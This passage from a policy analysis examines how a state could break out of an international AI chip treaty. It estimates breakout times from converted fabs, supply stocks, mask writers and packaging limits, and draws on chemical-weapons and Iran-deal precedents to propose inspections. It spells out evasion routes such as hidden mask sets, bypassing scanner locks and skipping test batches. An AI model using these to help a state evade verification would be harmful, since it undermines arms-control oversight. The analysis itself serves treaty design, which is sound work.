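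Yield knowledge is hard to copy or delete because engineers learn over years which defects a process causes and how to correct them. A team that spends five years on car chips will keep its general skills but lose practice with multi-patterning, and the machines will drift from their old settings. Lines converted back to advanced chips would therefore probably start with poor yields.

### How long real conversions took

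The closest precedent is in Lehi, Utah, where Texas Instruments bought a fab from the memory maker Micron for $900 million in October 2021. The fab had made an advanced type of memory, and Texas Instruments refitted it for 65- and 45-nanometre chips for industrial equipment and cars. Micron kept about $600 million of tools and other assets or sold them separately. Production began in December 2022, 14 months after the purchase, and Texas Instruments expected to spend about $3 billion on the site over time.

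In October 2015, Intel announced that it would convert a 65-nanometre logic fab in Dalian, China, to make advanced flash memory, at a cost of up to $5.5 billion. It planned to begin production in the second half of 2016, 9 to 14 months after the announcement. Flash memory requires less demanding lithography than advanced logic, and Intel could buy whatever tools it needed. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a company can re-equip a working fab than of how quickly a state could restore an AI chip line.

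Both projects were much faster than building a new fab, which takes two to four years. A working fab already has filtered air, very pure water, gas supplies, waste treatment, a strong power connection and people who know how to run them. Having these in place would also make a converted fab quicker to return to advanced chipmaking than a closed one.

### Converting the fab back

In the reference case, suppose the state converts 90 percent of its capacity and needs six months to restore it. The calculation is the same as for stored tools, with R now the number of months until the converted lines can process advanced wafers:

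T = 0.9R + 5.87 = 0.9 × 6 + 5.87 = 11.3 months.

The restored lines deliver their first accelerators in month 10. By then the unconverted tenth of the fab has made 240,000 H100-equivalents, and making the other 760,000 needed to reach 1 million takes another 1.3 months.

An R of six months is plausible if the advanced tools are still on site but idle. The state might need a month to clear car chips from the line and reconnect the tools, two months to qualify them, and three months to run a test batch through the full process. But a treaty shouldn't rely on the state running the test batch, because it could skip that step and accept more defective chips. If that reduced R to three months and halved the yield on the restored lines, breakout would take only 9.8 months.

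| Condition of the converted lines | Months to restore | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools in daily use on mature chips | 2 | 7.7 |
| Advanced tools idle on site | 6 | 11.3 |
| Advanced tools in storage, with their places left empty | 9 | 14.0 |
| Advanced tools in storage, with other tools in their places | 12 | 16.7 |
| Advanced tools destroyed | No return | 22.7 |

The restoration times are estimates, except for the nine months, which comes from the earlier storage example. A conversion that changes only the product adds nothing to breakout time, because the state needs two months to prepare masks anyway.

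If the state had instead closed the fabs with the same tools inside, it would have to clean and recertify the clean rooms, restart the utilities and rehire staff. If that took a year, breakout would take 16.7 months, so keeping the fabs active would shorten the warning by 5.4 months. How much longer a closed fab would take is uncertain and would depend heavily on how long it had been closed and where its engineers had gone.

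The last row of the table also leaves out the possibility that the state could use the converted lines for AI chips without restoring them. At 28 nanometres, 18,000 wafers a month would provide 72,000 H100-equivalents, more than the unconverted tenth of the fab. Breakout would then take 13.6 months instead of 22.7, even if every advanced tool had been destroyed. In practice, the state might not be able to package the roughly four million slow accelerators this would require or find memory for them. If the converted lines made 65-nanometre chips, which have about a quarter of the density, breakout would in theory take 18.8 months and require even more packages. Car and power chips that can use 65 nanometres or coarser are therefore much safer products for the converted lines than 28-nanometre chips.

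### What the chemical weapons treaty required

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules on converting factories. Fourteen states declared 97 chemical weapons plants, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses, according to OPCW (2025). Under Article V, reproduced on the legal site Lewik, a converted plant must be no easier to turn into a weapons plant than any other peaceful plant.

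Under the OPCW's verification rules, a state had to explain why it wanted to convert a plant and how it would prevent "standby" capacity for making weapons. It had to destroy all specialised equipment and eliminate the features that distinguished the buildings from ordinary ones. Its detailed plan had to show the layout and production flow before and after conversion. The converted plant could not handle the chemicals of greatest concern, and it could make other highly toxic chemicals only with the Executive Council's permission.

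For ten years after the conversion, inspectors could enter at any time, see all areas and equipment, and take samples. The state also had to report on the plant every year. After the ten years, the Executive Council decided what monitoring should continue. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, says that seven of the 23 plants remain under monitoring. In 2024 inspectors visited two in Libya but cancelled a visit to a former weapons plant in Iraq for security reasons, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024).

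In a fab, the rule on specialised equipment would require removing the EUV scanners, the surplus immersion scanners, and the cranes and floor openings built for them. The comparison with "any other peaceful plant" is less useful because an ordinary 28-nanometre fab can make AI chips, though slow ones. A converted fab could therefore pass that test and still shorten breakout.

A better model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for production plants temporarily used to destroy chemical weapons. Restarting weapons production at such a plant had to take at least as long as restarting it at a closed plant under maintenance. A chip treaty could also set a minimum reconversion time, and inspectors could test it by having the owner restore one small part of a line under supervision.

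### Fordow and Arak

The Iran deal converted two nuclear sites in very different ways. One was Fordow, which *Annex I*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), said would become a nuclear, physics and technology centre. Iran could have no nuclear material there for 15 years, and inspectors could visit daily. But six centrifuge cascades stayed. Iran and Russia were to modify two to make stable isotopes for uses such as medicine, and the other four kept nearly all their equipment.

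Fordow was very easy to convert back because its centrifuges were still there. On 5 November 2019 Iran asked inspectors to come the next day, and they saw that it had connected a cylinder of uranium gas. According to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019), the two cascades Iran was about to use had been spinning since January 2016, and the two meant for isotopes were still unmodified. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal* reports that enrichment began on 9 November, four days after Iran's request. The inspectors' access worked as intended but gave other governments almost no extra time. Fordow's few old centrifuges were not a near-term threat by themselves, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves*. A converted fab, however, could hold most of a state's chipmaking capacity.

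Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The deal required Iran to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete. Iran would then build a smaller reactor with foreign help. The new reactor would use low-enriched uranium and make no weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation, and Iran would send all its spent fuel abroad.

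This conversion lasted much better. According to Cyprus Mail's *Israeli strikes hit Iranian reactor being built, nearby plant, IAEA says* (2025), the reactor had not yet operated when Israel bombed it in June 2025, and Iran had planned to start it in 2026. IAEA (2025) records that inspectors had last verified the Arak commitment that May, almost six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's other limits. Disabling the original calandria had not removed every risk, however. In January 2019 Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for it. A chip treaty would face the same problem with spare scanner optics.

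Civilian projects were slow to arrive at both sites, and a state has little to lose by converting a plant back if the plant has brought it little benefit. Mature-node chips have a ready market, so a converted fab could earn money within a year or two. Its owner might still need subsidies, since these chips sell for much less than advanced ones.

### What inspectors would check

An agreement can't rely on the owner's description of a fab. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC fabs in China joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One made advanced chips and was under American sanctions, while the other could import advanced tools because it officially made only older chips. Patel and colleagues conclude that export controls should treat Chinese fabs as interchangeable, since nobody can control how a tool is used once it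 is in the country. Resident inspectors could monitor tool use better than export officials abroad, but the case shows why they would need to check neighbouring fabs too.

Inspectors could make five kinds of check:

- **Tools.** They match each machine's serial number to a step in the declared process. A tool that is more precise than its step requires has to leave or have a good explanation.
- **Layout.** They compare the floor with the agreed plan and look for empty bays that could hold an EUV scanner, and for tracks or tunnels to other fabs.
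- **Masks.** They measure the finest lines on each mask and count the masks for each layer. Several masks for one layer suggest multi-patterning.
- **Wafers.** They pick wafers at random, cut samples from them and measure the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope.
- **Shipments.** Besides the usual count of wafers in and dies out, they check a sample of the buyers. Unusually large dies would deserve a closer look.

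Tool checks matter most for breakout time. The other checks could still reveal a secret reconversion, because the fab would need test wafers and new masks months before it made its first AI chips.

Owners would worry about trade secrets, especially recipes, yields and customers' designs, but inspectors don't need most of this information. To check a mask or wafer, they could choose the sample and watch the fab's own staff measure it on a microscope that both sides had calibrated. The staff could cover the parts of the circuit not being measured, report only the line widths and destroy the sample afterwards. Detailed tool settings could stay in a sealed computer at the fab for use in a dispute.

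The Chemical Weapons Convention also offers a legal precedent, since its annex on confidential information is as binding as its main articles, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. None of this would stop inspectors from remembering what they saw, so owners might reasonably insist on inspectors who had never worked for a competitor and couldn't join one for several years.

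### When monitoring should end

Article VI, paragraph 3 of the MIRI draft ends the monitoring of a fab that closes or changes its purpose under the technical body's oversight, "if done satisfactorily". Scher and colleagues don't define "satisfactorily".

The rule is reasonable for a demolished fab but dangerous for one that still has advanced tools. Suppose monitoring of the reference state's converted fabs ends, and the state secretly spends six months restoring the lines and preparing masks for AI chips. When it withdraws, its full capacity of 20,000 wafers a month is available. The first accelerators arrive four months after withdrawal and the millionth H100-equivalent after 5.7 months, half the warning that continued monitoring would have given. If the state also processed some AI wafers before withdrawing, the warning would be shorter still.

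Other parts of the draft reduce this risk. Members could request a challenge inspection, but they would first need a reason to suspect the fab. The technical body also has to monitor plants that are "potentially producing" AI chips, which could include a converted fab, but Paragraph 3 seems to override that duty once the conversion is complete. The paragraph also fits poorly with Scher and colleagues' comment that even a total ban on new AI chips would require some monitoring, for instance to check that fabs made only other chips.

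Tying the end of monitoring to reconversion time could repair the draft. For the reference state, full monitoring could end once inspectors were confident that restoring the lines would take at least 18.7 months, the same threshold as for stored tools. That would usually mean the owner had destroyed the advanced scanners and the fab made chips at 65 nanometres or coarser. Even then, inspectors should keep the right to visit at short notice for ten years, as at converted chemical plants, and decide afterwards whether to continue. By then the state might be able to make its own scanners, and the building would still be suitable for them.

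## Controls on spare parts, photomasks and materials

A fab that keeps its advanced tools still needs deliveries of spare parts, photomasks, chemicals and gases, many of which come from a handful of foreign companies. An agreement could limit each state to a small stock of these supplies and require suppliers to stop deliveries if the state withdrew. Whether this prevents a breakout depends on how many wafers the fab can finish before its stock runs out and on how soon the state finds another source.

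### How far a stock goes

After deliveries stop, the number of wafers a fab can process is

wafers = permitted stock / use per wafer

In the reference case, a stock that covers 60 days of normal use is enough for 40,000 wafers, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That exceeds the breakout quantity, so a 60-day limit does not lengthen the breakout time of 7.7 months. In a fab capped at 2,000 wafers a month, 60 days' stock is enough for only 4,000 wafers, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. Making a million H100-equivalents takes about 33,000 wafers, which would use 50 days' stock at the reference fab and 500 days' stock at the capped one.

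These figures assume that the state saves its stock for AI chips. If the large fab kept making phone chips during the two months of preparation, it would use up all 60 days' supply before it started an AI wafer, so a state planning a breakout would stop making phone chips at once.

When the stock is too small, the fab has to wait for a substitute. Breakout time is then

T = T₀ + Z − (2 + D/30)

where T₀ is the breakout time with uninterrupted supplies, Z is the month in which a usable substitute arrives, and D is the stock in days. The 2 stands for the two months of preparation. The next table assumes that the substitute arrives in month 12.

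| Stock when deliveries stop | Breakout time in months, 20,000 wafers a month | Breakout time in months, 2,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 17.2 | 32.2 |
| 30 days | 16.7 | 31.7 |
| 60 days | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| 180 days | 7.7 | 26.7 |

For the large fab, a stock limit has no benefit at 50 days or more, so a 45-day limit would leave little margin. If engineers cut the use per wafer by a fifth, 45 days' stock would last 56 days. Chip designs worth 60 H100-equivalents per wafer would lower the 50-day threshold to 25 days, and a breakout quantity of 100,000 would lower it to five. The small fab doesn't lose the whole benefit until its stock approaches 500 days, so supply limits work much better alongside a capacity cap.

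The treaty should set the limit on stocks in litres, kilograms or numbers of parts. A limit set in days of normal use would allow larger stocks if the fab raised its use shortly before the state withdrew.

### Scanner parts and servicing

Scanners need constant attention, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. The lasers in immersion scanners wear out, and replacements usually come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. The American Enterprise Institute report says these scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. Fixing some faults also requires the maker's own software keys and procedures, according to Asia Times.

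Estimates of how long scanners would last without this support vary widely. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect China's advanced tools to become inoperable within a year. FDD Action (2026), a Washington lobbying group that favours a servicing ban, says such a ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, also thought imported tools could take years to fall into disrepair.

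Even the fastest decline would be too slow to stop the large fab. If its capacity fell steadily to zero over the 12 months after withdrawal, it could still process about 83,000 wafers after two months of preparation, enough for 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Under the same decline, the small fab could make only 250,000 H100-equivalents. If the decline took three years, the small fab could make about 960,000, almost a full breakout quantity.

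The small fab could also get parts from any surplus scanners its state had put in storage. In the earlier illustration, the state keeps two scanners running and stores 16, which it could strip for lasers, sensors and lenses. Destroying the surplus scanners or moving their key modules abroad would therefore make a parts limit more effective.

Parts in the supplier's own warehouses are another gap. ASML fills more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours, partly by storing parts close to its customers. A state that withdrew from the treaty could seize any parts stored on its territory, so inspectors would have to count them towards its permitted stock.

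A software lock might be a stronger control than withholding parts. ASML could issue keys that each scanner needed every month, and stop issuing them if a state withdrew from the treaty. The state's scanners would then all stop at about the same time instead of declining gradually. But the state would still have the machines and could try to bypass the lock, perhaps after practising in secret on one scanner. Before relying on the lock, negotiators could ask independent engineers to try to bypass it.

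### What servicing limits have done in China

American toolmakers, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, may not service tools in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, as ChinaTalk explains. SMIC has kept expanding despite the American ban, and SemiAnalysis expected its advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2026. This is only weak evidence of what a complete cut-off would do, because SMIC could still get help with its scanners, the tools it would find hardest to replace.

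In December 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML scanners with second-hand parts and help from outside engineers, well enough to sustain 7-nanometre production. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China, cites this reporting. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* concludes that such upgrades could recover a meaningful amount of advanced capacity.

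The US government has tried for years to close the servicing gap. When it first pressed allies to act, ASML expected little financial harm because the limits would affect only a few Chinese fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. An investigation published by the House committee in October 2025 found that China spent $38 billion on products and services from major foreign toolmakers in 2024.

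The main proposal now is the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026). Its ban on servicing covers repairs, calibration, training, software updates and remote advice. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. A House committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, according to BillTrack50. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that a later revision softened one clause on which fabs are covered but kept the 150-day deadline. In late November Congress was considering whether to attach the bill to its annual defence legislation, and a vote was expected around mid-December.

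The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on sales and servicing could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. China has about 343 of the company's immersion scanners.

Critics of the bill expect Chinese engineers to take over the work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued that a cut-off would push China to build an independent repair industry and permanently end ASML's influence. ChinaTalk supports part of this argument, since most of the engineers who service these tools in China are Chinese and would stay when their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace, although the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply lasers.

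In *Lithography War*, lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues that the bill would leave a Chinese toolmaker free to take ASML's scanners apart and collect the data they generate. The toolmaker could use that data to learn to build its own immersion scanners. ASML's finance chief also expects the bill to speed up Chinese competitors, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media.

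These objections are stronger against an export ban than against a treaty. A treaty would cut off servicing only after a withdrawal, and learning to copy a scanner takes much longer than the few months of a breakout. While the state complied, ASML's engineers would stay in its fabs, and the state would have less commercial reason to replace them. But it would know the cut-off was possible, and might develop its own parts and machines as insurance. Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, cites reports that one Chinese company plans to build 20 immersion scanners next year. Even at a third of the speed assumed earlier for ASML's machines, 20 scanners could process 12,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres without ASML's help.

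A slow cut-off gives a state time to stockpile. The bill would allow one extension of up to 90 days beyond the original 150, for a total of up to 240, but only if officials certified that the extension was worth the risk of further stockpiling. If the reference state used 240 days to stockpile 240 days' worth of supplies, it would have enough for 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A treaty's stock limits should therefore apply from the start, and deliveries should stop on the day a state gives notice of withdrawal. If deliveries continued through the twelve-month notice period in the MIRI draft, the reference state could finish its breakout before they ended.

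### Photomasks and mask writers

Unlike other supplies, each set of photomasks works for only one chip design. A state with no masks for AI chips and no way to make them would therefore face a fixed delay, even if it had a large fab.

To make a mask, engineers convert the chip design into instructions for a mask writer, a machine that draws the pattern with electron beams on a coated glass plate called a blank. They then develop, etch, inspect and repair the plate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey* gives results from ten mask makers in 2016 and 2017. An average set for the 7-to-10-nanometre generations had 76 masks, and each mask took almost 12 days, compared with six days at 28 nanometres. By 2019 the average for roughly the same generations was 11 days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results*.

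Writing takes only a small part of that time. Multi-beam writers, newer machines that draw with many electron beams at once, took an average of 12.14 hours per mask in a survey reported by TMCnet (2020). At that speed, one machine could write the 81 masks of TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 41 days. Inspecting and repairing the last masks would bring the total to just under two months.

The fab can start production before the mask set is complete because it prints the layers in order over about three months. It needs roughly one new mask a day, and a single multi-beam writer can produce almost two. The first wafers could start within two or three weeks of the design's completion, though a mistake in a mask for a late layer could ruin months of work. The two months of preparation in the reference case are therefore somewhat longer than necessary if the state has its own mask writer and the production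 line is ready.

Slower mask writers would cause a longer delay. If a treaty left the state with a single old machine that took three days per mask, the last of the 81 masks would be ready in month eight. The first accelerators would follow about a month later, and breakout would take 10.7 months. If the state had no writer and needed a year to obtain one and make enough masks to start, breakout would take 17.7 months even in the uncapped fab.

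Few companies can make the most advanced masks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have their own mask shops, and the main independent makers are Photronics in the United States and two Japanese companies, Dai Nippon Printing and Tekscend (formerly Toppan Photomask). Chipmakers' own shops have gained market share because leading-edge masks require so much investment, according to SEMI's *Lithography trends*. SMIC also makes masks for its own fabs.

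Mask-writing machines are a better target for controls than the mask shops that use them. In the *12th eBeam initiative survey* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), 95 percent of the industry experts surveyed agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers. Only IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan sell these machines in significant numbers. Older writers can still make masks for DUV scanners, so limits on multi-beam writers would do less to slow a state that made chips with DUV, as SMIC does.

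A treaty could require states to buy all advanced masks from approved foreign shops, where inspectors would check each design before shipment. Chip designers would worry about their secrets, although many already send complete designs to foreign manufacturers. If the state kept its own mask shop under inspection, the checks would reveal an AI design while the state complied but would not slow the shop after the state withdrew. Locking existing AI masks in a sealed room at the fab would also add no delay, for the same reason that sealing a warehouse of scanners adds none.

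Hidden masks are the main weakness of any such rule. Each mask is a glass plate about 15 centimetres square, so a full set would fit in a car. One set could also serve the whole reference fab, because at 20,000 wafers a month each mask has to print 667 wafers a day, less than a quarter of what one scanner can handle. EUV masks need replacing more often, as panellists explain in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, but a breakout might finish before they wore out. A state that had made AI chips before the agreement could also have kept an old set. Mask controls are still worth having, but negotiators shouldn't count the full 17.7 months towards a safety margin.

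### Blanks, resists, gases and polishing materials

The following table compares the main materials. The storage lives and substitution times are rough estimates and vary between products.

| Material | Main suppliers | How long a stock keeps | Time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask blanks | Hoya, AGC and Shin-Etsu, all Japanese | A year or more before coating with resist | Years for EUV, less for DUV |
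| Photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, all Japanese | Six to twelve months, refrigerated | One to several years for the finest layers |
| Speciality gases | Companies in several countries, including China | Often years, in cylinders | Months |
| Polishing slurries | Mainly American and Japanese companies | Six to twelve months | Months |
| Cleaning chemicals | Plants in most chipmaking countries | Months for hydrogen peroxide, longer for many acids | Weeks to months |

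Limits on ordinary mask blanks would achieve little because a breakout needs so few. The 2019 mask survey counted almost 600,000 masks from 11 companies, and one mask set for an advanced chip needs about 81 blanks. Only 2,789 of those masks were for EUV. That number has since grown, but suppliers could still track individual EUV blanks by serial number.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, is the most promising material to control. Khan compares it to printer ink cartridges and argues that cutting off the supply would reduce a fab's capacity faster than cutting off repairs. Resist also spoils, so a state can't stockpile it over many years. It would have to keep replacing old bottles, which gives inspectors more chances to notice unusual purchases.

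A breakout would use little photoresist, however. If each of 81 layers takes 2 millilitres, a wafer uses 162 millilitres, and the 33,000 wafers in a breakout use about 5,400 litres. One refrigerated lorry could carry that much. Inspectors would need to compare the suppliers' sales with the fab's wafer starts, and measure how much resist the coating machines use.

They would also have to look beyond the declared advanced fabs. Khan notes that each resist is specific to a type of lithography, such as EUV or immersion DUV. A fab that makes 28-nanometre chips for cars stocks immersion resists that might also suit 7-nanometre AI chips. The state in the earlier example makes 200,000 wafers a month at 28 nanometres. Each of those wafers takes 10 immersion exposures, while a 7-nanometre wafer takes 50. A 30-day stock of immersion resist in the older fabs would therefore be enough for 40,000 wafers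 at 7 nanometres, or 800,000 H100-equivalents at a mature yield, so the limit should apply to the whole country. EUV resist is easier to limit because only advanced fabs use it.

Controls on gases, slurries and cleaning chemicals would be less useful in a treaty, because a state with a large chemical industry could make many of these products itself. Fabs use special gases to deposit and etch films, clean chambers and run lasers. They polish layers flat with slurries, which contain fine abrasive particles, and wash wafers many times with very pure acids and solvents. A sudden cut-off could still stop a fab within weeks if its stocks were low, and the state would need to test each substitute because a trace of metal can ruin a wafer.

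### What happened when supplies stopped

The best-known test of material controls began in July 2019, during a dispute between Japan and South Korea over compensation for wartime forced labour. Japan started requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, used for etching and cleaning; certain photoresists; and fluorinated polyimide, used mainly in displays. South Korean chipmakers depended heavily on Japan for the first two and had at most a few months' stock.

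Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running despite Japan's export controls on hydrogen fluoride and photoresist. South Korean suppliers expanded production of hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2020. Photoresist was harder to replace. Samsung bought some from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium, and Japan began approving new shipments in August 2019. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

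This was a licensing delay, so it is weak evidence of how long the fabs could have run with no Japanese resist. It does show that chipmakers can replace a relatively simple chemical within months when they would otherwise have to close a fab. It also shows that a cut-off may fail if a supplier's foreign subsidiary keeps selling, so a treaty would have to bind the resist makers' plants in every member state.

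The war in Ukraine disrupted the supply of neon, which DUV lasers use. Ukraine's two main producers, which had made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, stopped work in March 2022. Prices rose sharply, but the major chipmakers continued production by using stocks, recycling gas and buying from other countries, including China. A neon limit would be a weak restraint on China because it produces neon and could also stockpile and recycle it.

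### Keeping civilian fabs supplied

Small stocks make ordinary accidents more damaging. If a fire or earthquake stopped a resist supplier for 60 days, a fab with a 30-day stock would lose a month's output, and the reference state would lose 20,000 wafers of phone and computer chips. Chipmakers hold reserves to avoid such losses, and many enlarged them after the shortages of 2021.

A joint reserve outside the state's territory could reduce this risk. The fab could keep 30 days' resist on site, while inspectors held another 90 days' supply in a neighbouring country. They would release it after confirming that the normal supplier had failed and that the fab was still complying. The reserve stock would have to be rotated into normal use before it expired, and roads or flights to the fab would have to stay open in an emergency.

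The IAEA has a similar arrangement for nuclear fuel. It keeps a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for member states that meet its safeguards conditions and lose their normal supply for political reasons. With this backup, states can be more confident about relying on imported fuel instead of building enrichment plants. A reserve of chipmaking supplies could give states a comparable reason not to build their own resist plants or mask writers.

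States would still fear pressure unrelated to AI, as South Korea experienced in 2019. A treaty could forbid suppliers from cutting off a complying state and let the reserve replace any missing deliveries. China would have the most reason to demand this. The United States has Photronics, Intel's mask shop and Cymer's lasers at home, and it might still get help from its allies after withdrawing, as with replacement scanners. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask the Netherlands and Japan to commit in advance to stopping deliveries to either country if it withdraws.

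## Limits on domestic chip design, memory production and packaging

Limits on supplies do little against a large fab, because a few weeks' stock is enough for a breakout. An agreement could go further and keep a whole production step out of the country. The state could process logic wafers at home, but would have to buy its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad or send its dies to another country for packaging. If it withdrew from the treaty, its fabs could still make dies, but it couldn't turn them into finished chips.

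### Uncapped logic, capped packaging

The smallest of the three flows (logic, memory and packaging) sets monthly output. Suppose the reference state keeps all 20,000 wafers a month but can package only 60,000 H100-equivalents a month at home. Then

T = 6 + 1,000,000 / 60,000 = 22.7 months,

as long as if the state had destroyed nine-tenths of its capacity. A memory limit of the same size has the same effect. The fabs can still make phone and computer chips at full capacity, because few of these need HBM or an interposer. Limits on packaging or HBM would therefore cost other industries much less than a cap on wafers.

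The drawback is that unfinished dies pile up. By month 12 the state would have made dies for 4.2 million H100-equivalents, and most would lack only packaging. Suppose a new line is ready K months after the decision and brings packaging back to 600,000 a month. Its first accelerators follow a month later, so

60,000 × (T − 6) + 540,000 × (T − K − 1) = 1,000,000

which simplifies to T = 0.9K + 3.17. For a breakout time of one year, the new line has to take at least 9.8 months. To preserve the full 22.7 months, it has to take 21.7.

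### How quickly a state could add packaging

CoWoS packaging has four main stages:

1. A fab makes interposers on a silicon wafer, with copper wiring on top and copper-filled holes running down into the silicon. The wires are far coarser than those on a logic die, so old lithography machines can print them.
2. A bonding machine places logic dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and joins them through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
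3. Resin fills the gaps, and a grinder thins the wafer from below until it reaches the copper.
4. A saw cuts the wafer into modules. Another machine mounts each module on a substrate, which connects it to a circuit board.

One bad joint can ruin the logic dies and all the memory in a package, so an inexperienced packager wastes expensive parts. But the bonders, grinders and moulding machines are much easier to obtain than EUV scanners because companies in several countries make them.

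TSMC dominates this kind of packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Intel, Samsung, Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor have smaller operations. SemiAnalysis, quoted by CNAS, described capacity in 2026 as "tight but easing", although a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 production from four million chips to three million. The United States already has the kind of split between chipmaking and packaging that a treaty might require. When TSMC's Arizona fab made its first wafers of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

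Two projects suggest how long it takes to set up a new packaging line. TSMC bought a display factory in Tainan in August 2024 and planned to start packaging there in the second half of 2025. Amkor broke ground on a plant in Arizona in October 2025 and plans to begin production in early 2028.

| How the state gets a full-size line | Months until the line is ready | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|---|
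| Adapts a plant that makes simpler packages | 6 (a guess) | 8.6 |
| Refits another kind of factory, like TSMC in Tainan | 11 to 16 | 13.1 to 17.6 |
| Builds a new plant, like Amkor in Arizona | About 27 | 22.7 |

A packaging limit alone is weak against a state with a large conventional packaging industry, such as China. It would work better if inspectors also counted bonders and checked what each plant could be converted to do.

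The limit should also apply to interposer area, not the number of packages. Epoch AI reports that between 2026 and 2028, TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 to 14 times the area a scanner can print in one exposure. If each of the 60,000 monthly packages were equivalent to four H100s, as NVIDIA's 2026 chips nearly are, breakout would take 10.2 months instead of 22.7. About 30 interposers for H100-sized packages fit on a wafer, so a cap of 2,000 interposer wafers a month would allow about 60,000 such packages a month, or fewer if they were larger.

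### Why HBM is harder to make

To make an HBM stack, a manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through ordinary memory dies and fills the holes with copper. It then grinds the dies thinner than a human hair and bonds 8, 12 or more of them on top of a base die that communicates with the processor.

Small defect rates compound in a memory stack because every layer has to work. If each of 12 layers has a 97 percent chance of being good, about 69 percent of stacks work. At 90 percent per layer, only 28 percent do. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites sources who give similar yields for HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, with about 70 percent at SK Hynix and 20 to 30 percent at China's CXMT.

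SK Hynix earned 50 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. CXMT is the fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, with a tenth of that market, but it is at least a generation behind in HBM. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. By late October Samsung was selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E.

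A state with no memory industry would need years to create one. New memory fabs take about as long to build as logic fabs, and CNAS notes that bankruptcies have reduced the industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Requiring such a state to import its HBM would probably delay breakout longer than requiring it to have its chips packaged abroad.

For a state that already makes ordinary memory, the steps added to make HBM matter most. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that CXMT had not yet built the tooling to convert its standard lines to HBM but would inevitably do so. Export controls cover some advanced bonding machines, but older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to make the vertical connections and stack the dies. A treaty that capped HBM only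 at CXMT would not cover these companies, so inspectors would have to count etching and bonding tools for HBM across the country.

### How much memory limits China

Estimates of China's HBM output depend heavily on yield. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* projected that Chinese manufacturers would make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators, assuming eight stacks per accelerator and a 70 percent yield. At the 20 to 30 percent yield that Reuters reports, the same production would supply only about 170,000 to 260,000 accelerators. That range includes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Huawei accelerators with Chinese HBM.

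Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calculates that China's logic fabs could make dies for 1.2 million Huawei Ascends in 2027 under pessimistic assumptions and over 6 million under optimistic ones, but that the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit the number of finished accelerators.

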